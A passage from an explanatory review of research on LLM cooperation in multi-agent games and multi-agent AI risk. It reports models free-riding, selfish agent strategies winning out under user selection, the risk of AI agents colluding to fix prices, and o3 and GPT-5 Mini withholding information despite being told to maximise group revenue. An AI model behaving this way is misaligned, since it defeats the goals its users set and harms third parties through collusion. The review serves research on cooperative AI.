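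In an earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, with each copy choosing its own moves. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could join either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, or a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and GPT-4o 13.7. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2.

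In their results, however, o3-mini cooperated more at higher reasoning effort. It contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. At low and medium effort it was rigid but hardly free-riding, mostly contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened.

Li and Shirado offer a cleaner test, because they also compared one model with itself. In a one-round public goods game with four players, GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rate fell only from 99% to 93% when they turned on its extended thinking. DeepSeek R1 never cooperated in this game, yet it wrote the robust strategies in the February study. This may be because playing 20 rounds can give a model a reason to cooperate that a single round doesn't.

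A broader survey, Affonso's (2026) *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found no general trend in cooperation from older to newer models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning made little difference where Affonso could compare the same model with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27% of the time with reasoning and 29% without.

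Reasoning may instead make cooperation more conditional. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that newer reasoning models based their choices more on how their partner played than older models without reasoning did. Such a model could look selfish in a one-round game and cooperative in a long one. The safest reading is that reasoning made several models from 2024 and early 2025 less cooperative, but that neither reasoning nor a later release date reliably makes models less cooperative now.

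### Why pairs and other groups cooperated

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a different collective risk game and got results that at first look like the opposite of those above. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a disaster may wipe out whatever they have kept. The LLMs choose every move themselves, and the researchers varied the chance of disaster from 0% to 100%.

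Four of the five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every risk above zero. Even when told that only its own final payoff mattered, Claude contributed 19.8 units at a 10% risk. At that risk, players would have kept 36 units on average if they all contributed nothing, compared with 20 if they met the target, so contributing benefited neither Claude nor the group. Without that instruction, four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk. Their cooperation looks more like a habit of contributing a fair share than a response to the risk.

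That habit is easy to follow in this game, because everyone can pay 2 units each round and hit the target exactly. In Willis and colleagues' game, a player can only pay or not pay, and the best result requires half the group to pay. Players can't contribute equally within a round and still get that result, which is why GPT-5 Mini resorted to schedules.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection. In a population of 6, it favoured Qwen3-235B, which paid less than the others and often skipped the last round. In a population of 30 at moderate and high risk, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly its fair share. The larger population helped cooperation, but each game still had six players. When the whole population plays in one game, whoever pays less than the others ends up with more than they do, but when there are several games, players in a failed one earn less than players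 elsewhere. Much the same mechanism protected groups of 4 in the 2026 study, where the population stayed at 512 and the groups grew.

In the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, 12 players met in pairs and aggression mostly died out. The 2026 study differed in its models, game, group size and copying rule. The models are unlikely to explain the different results. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model when Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the two-player experiment, yet its selfish strategies were the most successful in groups of 64 in two of the three games.

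Group size explains more, because cooperation in the public goods game almost vanished as groups grew from 4 to 64 in the revised study, even though the models, prompts and copying rule stayed the same. The type of game matters for a related reason. In a two-player game, a player can punish the defector without punishing anyone else. The copying rule probably matters less. The 2025 simulation replaced one player at a time and never reintroduced an attitude that had died out, but the gap between small and large groups remained when the 2026 study changed the strength of imitation. Running the 2025 rule on the group games would settle the point, but neither study did this.

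The revised study used only small, cheap models set to low reasoning effort, so it also leaves open whether larger models would behave the same way. Affonso found that Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, compared with 40% for Haiku, although the larger models faced only fixed opponents and played each game fewer times. Affonso measured how models behave when they aren't assigned an attitude. A larger model might cooperate more by default and still write more effective selfish strategies for a user who asks for them.

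## How far do the findings bear on cooperative AI and multi-agent risk?

Willis's experiments touch on two wider research agendas, cooperative AI and the study of how systems of many agents can fail. His coauthor Joel Leibo also helped write a central document of each. Willis's studies cite these documents only briefly. For instance, the revised 2026 paper cites the multi-agent risk document in a remark that few researchers have explored how models behave collectively. Willis and his coauthors do not make the detailed comparison that follows.

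### What cooperation requires

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued that AI researchers had concentrated too much on contests such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It proposed a field that would study how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, and named four things that help them do so: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

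Understanding means predicting what one's actions will lead to and how others will behave. Willis's tests mostly probe this ability. Tit-For-Tat, for example, only makes sense if the opponent will respond to retaliation and forgiveness. Willis and colleagues ran each strategy in the revised 2026 study against all 5,461 possible opponent histories in a four-player, seven-round game to see what it responded to. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies came closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had just cooperated, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to cooperating if at least one had. In the common pool game, the strategies seemed to respond mainly to how much of the resource was left, more than to the other players' behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues treat understanding the state of the world and understanding other players' behaviour as separate parts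 of understanding.

Both studies exclude communication, and how much this matters depends on the game. Talking does not help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the public goods game, because each player gains by defecting whatever the others promise. In the collective risk game, however, only half the group needs to contribute, and players who could talk could agree on which half. GPT-5 Mini tried to take turns and failed, as one would expect of players who cannot talk to each other.

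A commitment binds a player to a course of action in a way that others can rely on. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one player could solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by credibly promising to cooperate if and only if the other does, since the other would then prefer to cooperate. Willis's programs partly resemble such a promise, because each is fixed before the game starts and many cooperate only under certain conditions. But opponents cannot read the code, so they can discover those conditions only by playing. Even the simulated users who copy a successful peer learn only that peer's model and attitude. If agents could inspect each other's code, their strategies could serve as commitments. *CoopEval* lists such games as a topic for future work.

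Institutions are the norms, rules and authorities that shape what players can do and what they gain from it. Neither of Willis's studies includes one, but the revised 2026 paper suggests reputation systems, communication channels and limits on what agents can do.

### Cooperative skills that do harm

Dafoe and colleagues also warned that cooperative skills can do harm. People can cooperate against outsiders, as firms do when they fix prices. The same skills help with coercion, because a player who understands an opponent can see its weaknesses, and one who can make credible promises can make credible threats.

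Willis and colleagues credit the phrase "differential capabilities" to Dafoe and colleagues, who discuss the idea but don't use the phrase. Dafoe and colleagues ask which skills help cooperation more than coercion, and they worry that developers may find it hard to train skills for one without the other. In the 2025 study, self-critique helped aggressive strategies earn more by making them cooperate more, an example of how hard the two can be to separate.

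Dafoe and colleagues propose that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. One of their reasons is that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. They concede that this argument works best when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. In Willis's games, defection usually destroys value as well. In the public goods game, for example, each point a player keeps leaves the group one point worse off overall. If every agent became better at exploiting the others, the losses would add up rather than cancel out.

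### Conflict, selection and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research in this field. Its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), sorts failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but their actions do not fit together. In conflict, their goals differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, they cooperate where they should compete, at someone else's expense.

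Willis's studies mainly test for conflict, which here means an outcome when another would have been better for every player. Two players who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma are in conflict, because both could have done better. A player who exploits a cooperator is not, because any other outcome would leave the exploiter worse off. An unfair outcome therefore doesn't count as conflict unless it is also wasteful. Hammond and colleagues already had some evidence of such waste among LLMs. In GovSim, an earlier benchmark, 15 models managed shared resources such as a fishery, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Willis's work adds evidence about what happens as groups grow and as users switch to whatever gives them the highest payoff.

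Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. Willis's studies test one of them directly:

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Place in Willis's studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Private information leads to deception or failed bargains | Slight: agents cannot read each other's strategies |
| **Network effects** | Small changes in who connects to whom alter the whole group's behaviour | None: agents meet everyone or form random groups |
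| **Selection pressures** | Training or users' choices favour harmful behaviour | Central |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops | Slight: programs react to each other, but by fixed rules |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents miss mutual gains because they cannot make credible promises | Slight: agents have no way to commit |
| **Emergent agency** | Harmless agents combine into a group with new goals or abilities | None |
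| **Multi-agent security** | Groups of agents create new kinds of attack and weakness | None |

The concern about selection predates the report. Both of Willis's papers cite a 2024 survey for the claim that competition could push systems of agents towards bad outcomes. The survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, is by Usman Anwar and coauthors, including Lewis Hammond. Willis's simulations tested that claim, with mixed results. Selection mostly worked against aggression in pairs but favoured selfishness in groups of 64. These results support treating selection as a risk factor, but not assuming that it always does harm.

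Collusion is missing because the players in all four games are the only people affected, so cooperation never hurts an outsider. In a market, sellers who cooperate to keep prices high make their customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues report that German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. A test that counted only the stations' payoffs would score this as a success. Willis and his coauthors hope for alliances between copies of a model, but in a market such alliances could help the copies fix prices.

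### Failing to help when help is free

In the 2026 study, the collective risk game comes close to miscoordination when every agent has the collective attitude, since all of them are supposed to want what is best for the group. Apart from the failed turn-taking, the main problem is that more than the necessary half of the agents contribute. Across all possible histories, the collective strategies contributed between 70% and 91% of the time, depending on the model. Under the payoff rules, a group of 64 in which everyone contributes reaches a welfare efficiency of about 75%.

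Hammond and colleagues tested a purer case of miscoordination. They trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they described as telling drivers to pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but they warn that more capable models could make conflict and collusion worse.

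*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that greater capability will fix miscoordination. In the experiment, ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information and work on tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, and a sender keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing by helping. The researchers tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, although each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it completes itself. A simple policy of asking for every missing piece, sending whatever others request and submitting finished tasks at once completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

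Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Ratings on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena did not predict scores across eight models, all from 2025, though eight are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

To find out why models failed, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

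The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini than for GPT-5 Mini and o3. In ordinary runs, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, and its score fell from 50% to 17% only when software made the requests instead. More requests should have helped a model that was willing to share, so the volume of automatic requests may itself have disrupted its behaviour. GPT-5 Mini answered 45% of requests in ordinary runs and o3 answered 60%, which is more consistent with withholding.

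Spelling out the best policy roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled with the task, while a small payment for sharing helped those that withheld. The result is a caution about the collective attitude in Willis's work, because an agent instructed to help the group may not do so even when it has nothing to gain from selfishness.

### Changing the agents or changing the rules

The revised 2026 paper is more cautious than the February version about having developers build in a bias towards collective welfare. It proposes only to test whether such a bias would change the outcome of selection. *CoopEval*, by Emanuel Tewolde and coauthors, doesn't mention Willis but objects to such approaches in general because they depend on well-meaning users or providers to adopt them. Hammond and colleagues similarly doubt that changing agents' objectives will help when self-interested companies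 develop the agents independently, but are more hopeful about removing traits such as vengefulness from training data.

Willis's results lend the objection some support. In the revised study, Gemini's selfish strategies were unusually restrained in the public goods game. Groups made up entirely of selfish Gemini agents still did well, while groups of selfish GPT agents earned nearly the minimum. But once simulated users could switch models, selfish GPT agents took over the groups of 64, and selfish Gemini agents ended at 16% of the population. Gemini's restraint did not protect the group, because users switched to the less restrained GPT. The two models differ in other ways too, so the result may not be due to restraint alone. It also does not show what would happen if every developer adopted the same bias.

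The *CoopEval* team instead left the models selfish and changed the rules. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game in which players gain by undercutting each other's prices, and one in which a player must decide whether to trust another with an investment. They then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
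- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party move for them, under a plan that everyone can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so that nobody loses by delegating.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

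An example shows why contracts can be so effective. In *CoopEval*'s version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is the better move whatever the other player does.

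The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the results below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common:

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
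| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | Not calculated |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 23% | Not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

Selection therefore made outcomes worse without a mechanism and much better with repetition, mediation or contracts. This is the best evidence that the race to the bottom in Willis's large groups is avoidable, because the improvement does not depend on anyone's goodwill. The results also bear on which institutions to try first, since reputation comes first on Willis's list of suggestions but was the least effective mechanism here. With reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

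It is unclear whether these mechanisms would work in large groups, since no game in *CoopEval* had more than three players. Willis's games already include repetition, which was not enough to sustain cooperation in groups of 64. Cooperation is also harder in his games because the agents know which round is the last, whereas *CoopEval*'s players never do. Contracts need someone to observe what each player did and enforce the payments, and mediation needs a third party that everyone trusts. In Willis's example of an overloaded API, the operator might fill this role by charging heavy users. *CoopEval* also warns that its mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders.

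### From simulations to deployed agents

Several of the simplifications in Willis's 2026 study make cooperation harder than it might be in practice. In the revised version, agents are anonymous and see only how many players cooperated, so they cannot reward or punish anyone in particular. Many real services require an account, so at least the operator can identify who is overusing them. The open web is closer to the study's assumption of anonymity, as SourceHut's trouble with disguised crawlers suggests. The study also allows only two moves, which rules out compromises such as the equal shares that most models paid in Huynh and colleagues' experiment.

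Testing fixed code could understate or overstate how much deployed agents would cooperate. An agent that can reconsider partway through might repair cooperation after it breaks down, or might notice sooner that nobody is punishing it for taking more.

The simulated users copy others based only on payoff. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out brand loyalty, the difficulty of switching and everything else people want from an assistant. The simulated users can also tell whose agent is doing better, which may be hard for real users when the benefit is a slightly faster API response. If real users are slower to switch, the pressure towards selfishness would be weaker but might not disappear, since large groups did badly even when users responded only weakly to payoffs.

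Willis and colleagues reply that their results are "indicative of risks and cross-model differences", not precise predictions. They add that their 2,000-generation simulations show where selection leads, but not how long it would take. This is a reasonable defence of their warning about large groups, because the pattern appeared in both versions of the study and follows partly from the payoffs themselves. It is a weaker defence of the differences between models, because the ranking changed between versions.

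It also does not show how likely the bad outcomes are. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well multi-agent simulations match real deployments, but neither of Willis's papers compares its results with the behaviour of deployed agents.
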